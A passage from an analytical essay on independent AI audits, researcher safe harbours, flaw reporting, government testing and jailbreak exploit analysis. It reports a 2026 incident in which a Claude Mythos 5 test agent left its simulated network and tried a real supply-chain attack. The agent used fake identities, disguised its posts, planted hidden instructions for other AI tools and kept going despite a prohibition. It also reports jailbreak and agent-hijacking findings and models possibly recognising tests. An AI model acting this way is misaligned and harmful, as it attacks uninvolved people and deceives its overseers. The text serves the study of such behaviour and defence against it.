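To prevent this, the proposal includes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American non-profit that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Governments would have final approval over the new body's standards, but it could pay its staff more than a government agency could. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and sometimes have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. It could fine auditors, withdraw their credentials or refer serious violations for enforcement. To limit political and commercial influence, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a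 significant share of the seats.

Congress created the PCAOB after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, and its record is mixed. Its inspectors have repeatedly found careless audits that followed procedure but risked missing larger problems. An AI version would also need legislation, and until then Brundage and colleagues would rely on pressure from customers, investors and insurers. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a different body that would both fund and accredit evaluators. Who should pay for audits is also disputed. Brundage and colleagues recommend research on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but they don't choose one.

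### Cost, capacity and false comfort

A million dollars is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing. Engineers' time and the exposure of secrets are probably greater burdens for them. But Brundage and colleagues accept that even a low-level audit could persuade a startup not to launch a product. They would match the level of audit to the risk and automate what they can. They also argue that one credible audit could save many customers and insurers from doing their own checks. That requires customers to trust the result, and if auditing stays voluntary, companies that skip it will have lower costs. They therefore propose that governments require audits when buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and they leave open a wider legal requirement.

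The shortage of auditors is harder to answer. In January 2026, the specialised organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, accrediting newcomers and combining large professional firms with small specialist groups. Anthropic has begun something similar, working with the consulting firm Accenture as well as METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. But a consulting firm can supply staff much faster than it can supply people who know how a frontier model might mislead its testers.

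Demand for audits is growing quickly. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Brundage and colleagues warned that if requirements outran capacity, auditors would have an incentive to churn out poor work. The small number of clients is also a problem, because other fields often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to independence. A firm that audited only these six companies, for equal fees, would get almost 17% of its income from each.

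Box-ticking is a familiar failure in financial auditing, and it could be worse in AI because the checklist would soon be out of date. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, finds that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues would set general goals in the standards and let auditors choose their methods and widen an audit if they found something unexpected. This is sensible, but it makes it easier for companies to look for a lenient auditor. They acknowledge this tension and rely on standard contracts and the oversight body to manage it, so this flexibility would be riskiest in the years before that body exists.

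Audits may also reassure people more than they should. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap, because the public thinks an audit rules out fraud when the auditor has promised much less. Brundage and colleagues reply that every report should state its assurance level, its scope and anything the auditor could not examine. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion. These rules would help an insurer or a regulator more than a customer who sees only that a company has "passed an audit", especially at AAL-1, where the work would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. The danger grows if the law rewards companies simply for passing an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone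 worse off.

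## The case for scrutiny that developers do not arrange

Until a law requires company-wide audits, a developer can refuse them. Two groups of critics think developers have too much control when they can choose their auditors or refuse to be audited at all. One group relies on outside researchers, journalists and the people a system affects, and wants companies to stop obstructing them. The other wants public bodies to test models, with the legal power to make companies comply.

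### Researchers, journalists and affected people

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued for outside scrutiny before ChatGPT existed. Their evidence came from narrower systems used in areas such as hiring, policing and tenant screening, where people with no tie to the company had exposed some of the worst failures. The outsiders' findings led to lawsuits, congressional hearings and voluntary moratoriums, and some companies withdrew or redesigned their products. Yet the laws proposed at the time mostly relied on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control.

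One objection to internal audits is the conflict of interest. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans. Internal audits also tend to serve a company's customers rather than the people its products affect. A company that sells software to police forces will ask whether the software meets the needs of the police, but the residents whose safety it affects may want something different.

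Raji and colleagues don't claim that outsiders are enough, and they note that journalism and academic studies are not audits in the conventional sense. Companies can also ignore outsiders' results or exploit their methods. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy under a test devised by the American Civil Liberties Union, but the test did not address how the company had collected its photographs, which was the subject of lawsuits against it. Raji and colleagues also compared audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that all of them gave the auditor some way to see confidential information, which outsiders who study AI rarely have.

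To find out whether a general-purpose model will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects, so some researchers choose less sensitive topics or share their findings only with close contacts.

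Longpre and colleagues drew these observations from informal discussions with people in the field, which show that researchers are worried but not how much research the worry has prevented. According to Stanford HAI, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said at the Stanford workshop in October 2024 that real examples of chilled research would be very helpful in arguing for legal protection, presumably because advocates did not have many.

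Longpre and colleagues propose a remedy with two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who work in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts. The technical promise is harder to keep because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts to protect, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. They consider the companies' own researcher access programmes a poor substitute, partly because of a strong impression that it helps to know someone at OpenAI.

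More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven leading developers whose policies it examined offered comprehensive protection.

### Getting a flaw to the people who can fix it

A safe harbour protects the person who finds a flaw but doesn't get the flaw repaired. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, a former penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems), told the Stanford workshop that penetration testing had rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, while AI research had none. A flaw in a model that a developer offers through an API also affects every company that builds on that model, and the finder may not know which of them to contact.

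Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a reporting system to solve this problem. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Nobody has to have attacked the system, so dangerous medical advice to an ordinary user would count. Suppose a researcher discovers a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its refusals, and it works on three companies' models. The report would go through these steps:

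1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third question ends the normal process, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal, and the researcher gets directions to the proper authorities.
2. The form asks further questions that depend on those answers. It has up to 30 fields, of which six are compulsory. Developers want to know the exact version of the model and whether the researcher used it through a website, an API or another company's product, since they need this to find the fault.
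3. The software shows the company policies that the flaw may violate and suggests who should receive the report.
4. The researcher downloads the report or sends it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases in a single submission. The format is machine-readable, so recipients can sort reports automatically.

Each developer would then handle the report through its disclosure programme, a set of published rules on what outsiders may test, how they should report what they find and what protection they get. A programme that also pays for reports is called a bug bounty.

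A researcher who finds a flaw shared by three developers' models would currently have to fill in three different forms. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three systems allowed anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks anyone who finds a vulnerability that affects several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres where recipients subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models. This would help most when the finder does not know who else is affected.

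Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave feedback on the single report. It is a good design, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. Sending details of an unrepaired flaw to many organisations also makes a leak more likely. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally and by letting the finder choose the recipients.

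The bigger obstacle may be that many companies don't want the reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that did, 91% covered ordinary security breaches but only 27% covered jailbreaks. Companies have some excuse, because a programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, whereas nobody knows how to remove every jailbreak from a model. But jailbreaks are still flaws, and an auditor would want to know how many reports of them a company had turned away.

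### Who offers a safe harbour, and on what terms

The most generous terms come from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, but developers have to choose to adopt them. In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party sues. HackerOne's guidance, *Safe Harbor*, adds that an organisation should not decide on its own whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. The announcement did not name any frontier developer that had adopted these terms.

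American researchers cannot fully rely on government protection instead. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. However, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. Someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist abuse, for instance, may not have found a security flaw in the department's sense. In 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* observed the same gap in company protections, which covered security research but not safety research.

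Anthropic's terms still fit that description. Under the bounty rules it published in May 2026, the company will not take legal action against researchers who "in our sole determination" make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. The programme covers infrastructure and code but not jailbreaks or harmful outputs. Researchers need Anthropic's written permission before they reveal a vulnerability to anyone else. The company accepts reports of jailbreaks by email and pays for some through a separate scheme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which requires researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

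OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty in March. It pays, for example, for attacks in which an attacker's text takes over a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are again out of scope, and the announcement does not set out a safe harbour. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on all of its biosafety questions. Both companies will pay for jailbreaks, but they keep much of this work in programmes whose members they select, a practice Longpre and colleagues object to.

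### Cathedral and Anthropic

A dispute in October 2026 concerned how far outsiders may go when testing an AI company's security. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools to government and business. It used AI agents to look for a way into Anthropic under the company's bug bounty. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed both sides' accounts from the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report.

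According to Cathedral, the agents took less than 12 hours to find a route through weaknesses in business software that Anthropic and other companies buy from outside suppliers. The researchers reached meeting notes, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages about advanced models. Cathedral described this as a warning to American companies that ordinary office software can expose even the most advanced organisations. It said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

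Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI systems' code or any model weights. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into the company's own software, which makes the figure in the headline of *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) less impressive. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done.

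The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review the draft. Stamos thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he added that many companies struggle with this risk.

On the public evidence, the finding was real and useful. A model evaluation would have missed it, and it resembles the boundary mismatch that Brundage and colleagues warn about, in which a company protects its product better than its internal systems. Cathedral's conduct is much harder to judge. Under the May rules, researchers were to avoid accessing data and to exploit a weakness only as far as they needed to prove it. Reading a few salary records might be necessary proof or an obvious violation, depending on what the researchers could have shown without them.

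Even if Cathedral had followed every rule, Anthropic could not have given it permission to attack software that belonged to someone else. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy excluded suppliers' systems for this or a similar reason, and HackerOne's model terms likewise cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A safe harbour from one developer therefore cannot protect a researcher who follows a weakness into a supplier's product, as a real attacker would.

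The other limit is the lack of a neutral judge. Under its own terms, Anthropic judges good faith in a dispute about its own security, while Cathedral, which sells protection against such attacks, gains from making the problem sound alarming. At a 2024 red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON, participants received written statements of each model's intended use and scope, and an independent panel settled disputes over their reports. A similar panel could rule on cases like Cathedral's if developers agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

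### Government testers

Governments can give testers secret knowledge about weapons and staff with security clearance, which volunteers lack. But their two best-known testing bodies depend largely on developers' cooperation. In August 2024, the American institute that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. Britain's AISI also works by agreement, so Anthropic could leave it out of the testing of Mythos 5.1. Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download, and in 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

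The two institutes publish their work unevenly. In late 2024 they released joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both have since written about general problems such as models that cheat in evaluations, and AISI published an account of its own test that went wrong in July 2026. But findings about a new model may reach the public mainly through the developer's system card, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have said government researchers found previously unknown vulnerabilities and attack techniques in their models, according to CyberScoop. Withholding the details makes sense until the flaws are fixed, but it also means outsiders can't tell whether the developer has fixed them.

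### Amodei's argument for power to block a release

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to replace this voluntary system. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that disclosure laws were the right policy in 2023 and 2024, when people could foresee serious dangers but not their form, and that a detailed safety law would probably have required the wrong things. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, and that under a fixed list of requirements, trivial items are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are left out.

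Amodei believes the situation changed in 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. He expects that biological risks may soon follow. He therefore wants governments to treat frontier models like aircraft, which must pass technical tests before carrying passengers. He thinks President Trump's executive order on AI should go further, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), which covered the essay on 10 June.

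Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. It would look for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If the results were unacceptable, the government could block or reverse the release. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their weights, commission regular attacks on their own defences and promptly report serious incidents.

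This would take away the developer's most important choice, which is whether to accept scrutiny at all. Anthropic excluded AISI less than three months after the essay appeared, which shows that a voluntary system guarantees little even when the head of the company favours compulsory testing.

However, a regulator that can act only on releases would be too late to prevent harm from internal testing. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, came out of OpenAI's internal testing. Amodei's rules on security and incident reports would help only partly, because a report comes after the harm.

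### Capacity, secrecy and power

The value of compulsory testing depends on the testers, and public agencies have missed important problems before. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, regularly tested commercial face recognition systems. Raji and colleagues point out that for years NIST failed to measure how error rates differed between demographic groups. The question drew attention only after an outside audit by Buolamwini and Gebru. Raji and colleagues also criticise the Food and Drug Administration for largely deferring to companies' own limited test data on medical devices that use AI.

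Outsiders noticed demographic differences in accuracy that NIST had overlooked, and NIST then established how widespread they were. It could test many more systems than two academics could, and it found that some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The case is therefore less damning to NIST than it looks, and using both outside researchers and a government agency is probably a better model for AI than choosing between them.

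Amodei accepts that regulators often lack the information they need, and licensing private testers would let the state use their expertise. But his comparison with aviation is awkward here, because the FAA, which he cites as a model, let Boeing certify most of the 737 MAX itself.

Secrecy becomes a more serious problem once a government can block a product. A redacted summary may be acceptable when the government only gives advice. But if an agency blocked a model on evidence that only it and the developer had seen, customers and rival companies could not tell whether the danger was real. A wrongful approval would be even harder to detect, because the model would look much like a safe one. Independent technical reviewers with security clearance could check both kinds of decision, but someone other than the testing agency would have to appoint them.

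Brundage and colleagues' worry about political investigations applies even more to an agency that can block a release. A government could delay a release from a company that had criticised it, or approve one from a company that had promised it favours. Amodei shares the concern and writes that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He would limit the blocking power to the four named risks and require protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his essay does not explain how that protection would work.

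Limiting the power to the four risks also leaves out discrimination, bad medical advice and encouragement to self-harm, so a model could pass every compulsory test and still cause these harms. Researchers, journalists and the people affected would still have to find them, often with no more access than an ordinary customer.

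## Beyond scores: analysing exploits and recommending guardrails

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer learns that a guardrail failed at least once. To repair the guardrail sensibly, someone has to do exploit analysis, which means finding out what caused the failure, which other requests it affects, and how much work an attacker would need to repeat it.

### From a failure to a repair

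The hypothetical assistant refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous chemistry requests, so the auditor begins by trying to reproduce the ten that got through. A model's output is partly random, so an assistant may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If the auditor sends each of the ten another 50 times, six might succeed once or twice and the other four more than 40 times. The six belong in the report because an attacker can also ask 50 times, but the four probably have a common cause. When the auditor reads those four, they notice that all of them use the same unusual phrasing.

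The auditor then looks for the layer that failed. This assistant has three: a filter on incoming messages, the model's own trained refusals, and a filter on outgoing answers. The logs show that the first filter flagged none of the requests. With both filters off, the model refuses the four requests when they are worded plainly but answers them when they use the unusual phrasing. The last filter scored the answers just below its blocking threshold. This matters because an engineer can change a filter's threshold in a day, while retraining the model may take weeks.

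To test how widely the weakness applies, the auditor rewords 200 other dangerous requests, including some from biology and cybersecurity, to use the same phrasing, and tries them on the original assistant and the company's other models. If 150 succeed on the original assistant, the benchmark's 1% failure rate mainly measured how rarely its questions used that phrasing.

Auditors next estimate how much skill, time and money an attacker would need. One way is to give the system to several testers of different ability and record how many hours each needs, how much they spend, and how many of their accounts the company suspends. A weakness that a novice finds in an afternoon is much more urgent than one that takes specialists a month, unless the specialists' method is easy to copy once found.

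The severity of an exploit depends on what it takes to carry out and how much harm the answers could do. A chemist has to read the answers, because a model whose guardrails have been bypassed may still be wrong. An answer that repeats a school textbook matters less than one that corrects the mistake that makes most amateurs fail. It also helps to test a helpful-only version of the model. If even that version cannot give dangerous help, the guardrail has still failed, but the immediate damage is small.

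The auditor reports all this privately and recommends a repair, perhaps a lower threshold on the last filter. After the company makes the change, the auditor repeats the 200 requests and adds new ones by a tester who does not know how the repair works. The auditor also sends 1,000 legitimate questions like those students, pharmacists and safety officers ask. If the assistant refused 20 of these before the repair and refuses 90 after, the company will be under pressure to undo it. Training the filter to recognise the phrasing might then be a better recommendation than making it stricter for everyone.

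Penetration testers have followed roughly the same sequence for decades. They agree the scope in writing, break in, describe each weakness with a severity rating and a suggested repair, and often return to check that the repair works. Many use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores weaknesses from 0 to 10 based on the damage an attack could do, how complex it is and what privileges it requires.

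The comparison with software bugs is less helpful for repairs, because jailbreaks are harder to remove. A company can train a filter on the reported examples and still miss close variants, so repeating the original attack is a much weaker retest for a model than for ordinary software. Stricter filters also often block honest customers, which bug fixes rarely do.

### What 300 clean attempts prove

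If the auditor makes 300 fresh attempts in the retest and all fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 0.0099, or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true rate were higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this bound.

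If an attack succeeds in 1% of tries, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 tries. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has at most a 1% chance of success, an auditor would need about 30,000 attempts without the guardrail failing.

Neither figure holds if real attackers behave differently from the tester. Attackers learn from refusals, so their hundredth try is usually better than their first, and someone who has copied a working exploit may succeed every time. The figures can also overstate the risk, because a company that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests may never allow a hundredth try. The auditor's attempts may not be independent either. If the 300 attempts are rewordings of ten ideas, the evidence may be closer to ten attempts than to 300, and ten failures in ten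 attempts give an upper bound of about 26%. The 1% applies to one tester's methods, so readers need a description of those methods to use it.

### Guidance on when the evidence is enough

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the British institute wrote for developers, sets out a process in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A usage policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
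2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep dangerous users out altogether, and some keep the other two kinds effective over time.
3. Document the evidence that they work, such as red-teaming of single safeguards and of the whole set, tests on fixed datasets, and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
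4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so.

The first step is probably the most valuable to an auditor. Without a stated requirement, a developer can describe almost any failure as one the safeguard was never meant to prevent. The last step is weaker because the developer makes the decision. AISI sees value in showing the justification to relevant third parties and publishing a redacted version, but it does not say who should prevail if a reviewer disagrees. The principles also do not cover model theft, so a company could follow all five steps and still have its weights stolen.

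Even good evidence can be hard to turn into a decision. A developer might learn that specialists needed three weeks to defeat a safeguard and still not know whether that is long enough. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes existing evaluations as a patchwork that is difficult to connect to real decisions. It proposes that the developer first use red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then put that estimate into a quantitative "uplift model" of how much the assistant would help people who want to do harm. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this work as a way to link test results to release decisions.

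This is better than comparing success rates, because risk depends more directly on the time and skill an attacker needs. The developer must also write down assumptions that an auditor can dispute, such as how many people would persist for three weeks. The effort estimate still depends on how closely the red team resembles the attackers it represents, and later calculations cannot correct a poor match.

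### What government testers found in 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published accounts of about a year's work with AISI and CAISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers the classifiers that guard models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against jailbreaks. The government testers received prototypes of the classifiers before launch and versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. They also got helpful-only models, design details, a list of known weaknesses, the detailed content rules, and the classifiers' scores for each message as they tested.

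With this access they found several kinds of weakness, both before and after release. One flaw let harmful requests bypass an early classifier entirely, and Anthropic patched it. Other weaknesses let attackers disguise harmful content, so Anthropic improved its detection. One universal jailbreak exposed such a general problem that Anthropic rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards instead of blocking that single exploit. The testers also built software that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Such automation could give less skilled attackers results that used to take an expert.

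The decision to rebuild shows why exploit analysis is useful, because Anthropic could not have known from a success rate alone whether it faced one bad exploit or a whole class of them. But the testers' access to classifier scores makes severity harder to estimate. A criminal could not see those scores while adjusting an attack, and so might take far longer to find the same exploit. Anthropic's account doesn't include times, costs or the number of legitimate requests that the repaired classifiers refused.

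OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) appeared on the same day. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which acts on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have remotely controlled a user's session and impersonated the user. The exploit worked about half the time and combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking the AI agent. Testing the model alone would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security test might well have missed the hijacking. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

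AISI worked more slowly on the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, attacking them in repeated rounds. Its testers had helpful-only models and could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for dangerous content. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement and its classifier training in response. Both companies and CAISI say the collaboration was a success and led to concrete improvements. They are probably right, but all of them benefit from saying so, and an independent retest of the fixes would be stronger evidence.

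### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

Comparable work in 2026 has expanded from studying what users can extract from a model to studying what a model does on its own while pursuing a task. The most instructive case is AISI's July test, in which agents went beyond the simulated network.

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It ran seven models through them 122 times in all. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were disabled.

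Between 25 and 28 July, one agent running Claude Mythos 5 failed to find a way into the simulated network and turned to a real one. AISI reported in August that the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches a target through software the target might use. The agent researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code and created several false identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding tools.

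A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found that no harm resulted but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). This is not a clean estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it left behind.

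AISI's first explanation was that the task was very hard, that a faulty prompt in a number of runs led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope, and that nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. Yet in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had all the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also stressed this doubt, which affects the choice of fix because clearer information might be enough if the agent mistook a real person for part of the exercise.

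### Replaying the attack

In October the institute published an investigation of that question, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When an agent's record of a long task grows too long, the model condenses it into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took one such summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced words such as "persona", which wrongly implied that the maintainer was fictional. They also added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the agent was on the real internet.

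From each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task. During the continuations, another program simulated the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine clarification counts, from zero to 16. Because they combined the clarifications at random, the results show the effect of adding more clarifications but not which one matters most.

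With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. An honest mistake therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour, and giving it better facts would not have been enough to fix the problem.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary with all 16 clarifications. Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 replays. The researchers were right to find this concerning, but the instruction also seems to have stopped the other 22. This is the most practical result in the investigation for someone recommending guardrails, because a direct prohibition did far more than any amount of information about who would be hurt. The prohibition was still not reliable, and with only 25 samples, the true rate of disobedience could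 plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A prohibition might work better in the user's or developer's own instructions, where it would normally appear, than in a summary.

"Continuing" here includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. The gap between the models' answers and their actions also depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison answered yes but frequently continued anyway. The gap was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

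Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that the models made when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was staged, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 17%, it reasoned that a responsible exercise would never send anyone to attack a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, even though the date was correct.

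Every clearly invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help complete a task, whether or not they are true. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, because they lacked detailed information about the training. Another weakness is that they used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to classify all the responses.

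After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have raised the alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Auditors could reasonably recommend a monitor that checks whether an agent's actions follow its instructions and gives little weight to the agent's own account of them.

### From one incident to a hundred scenarios

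A single incident may be unrepresentative, however well it is analysed. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which a model could be tempted to attack an uninvolved party, and ran eight models through them two to five times each. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone out of scope, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not.

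| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

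Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but Opus 5.5 mostly held back because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it could not see how to carry the attack out. The same obstacles might not stop GPT-5.5 with better tools, or a more capable successor.

GPT-5.5 also shows the limits of the earlier arithmetic. It had no deliveries in 500 runs, so the quick formula gives an upper bound of 0.6%. Yet in the replays of the July incident, it frequently continued the attack. The two measures differ because the replays also counted preparation and began with an attack already under way. The upper bound doesn't account for this kind of difference between a test and the world.

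The low rates of the newer Anthropic models are harder to interpret. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the later models did so much more often. The later models may have better values, or they may be better at recognising this kind of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on which explanation is right. The published results cannot settle the question, so an auditor asked to confirm that Anthropic had fixed the problem could say only that the behaviour has become rare in tests the models may recognise.

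AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, entirely in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reported more attack activity than from earlier OpenAI models. In 89% of runs, however, Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave better if it believed that real people were involved. The researchers reply that the attacks were outside its instructions in any case. They also advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model says it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said so while it was attacking a real person.

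### Why audits need containment

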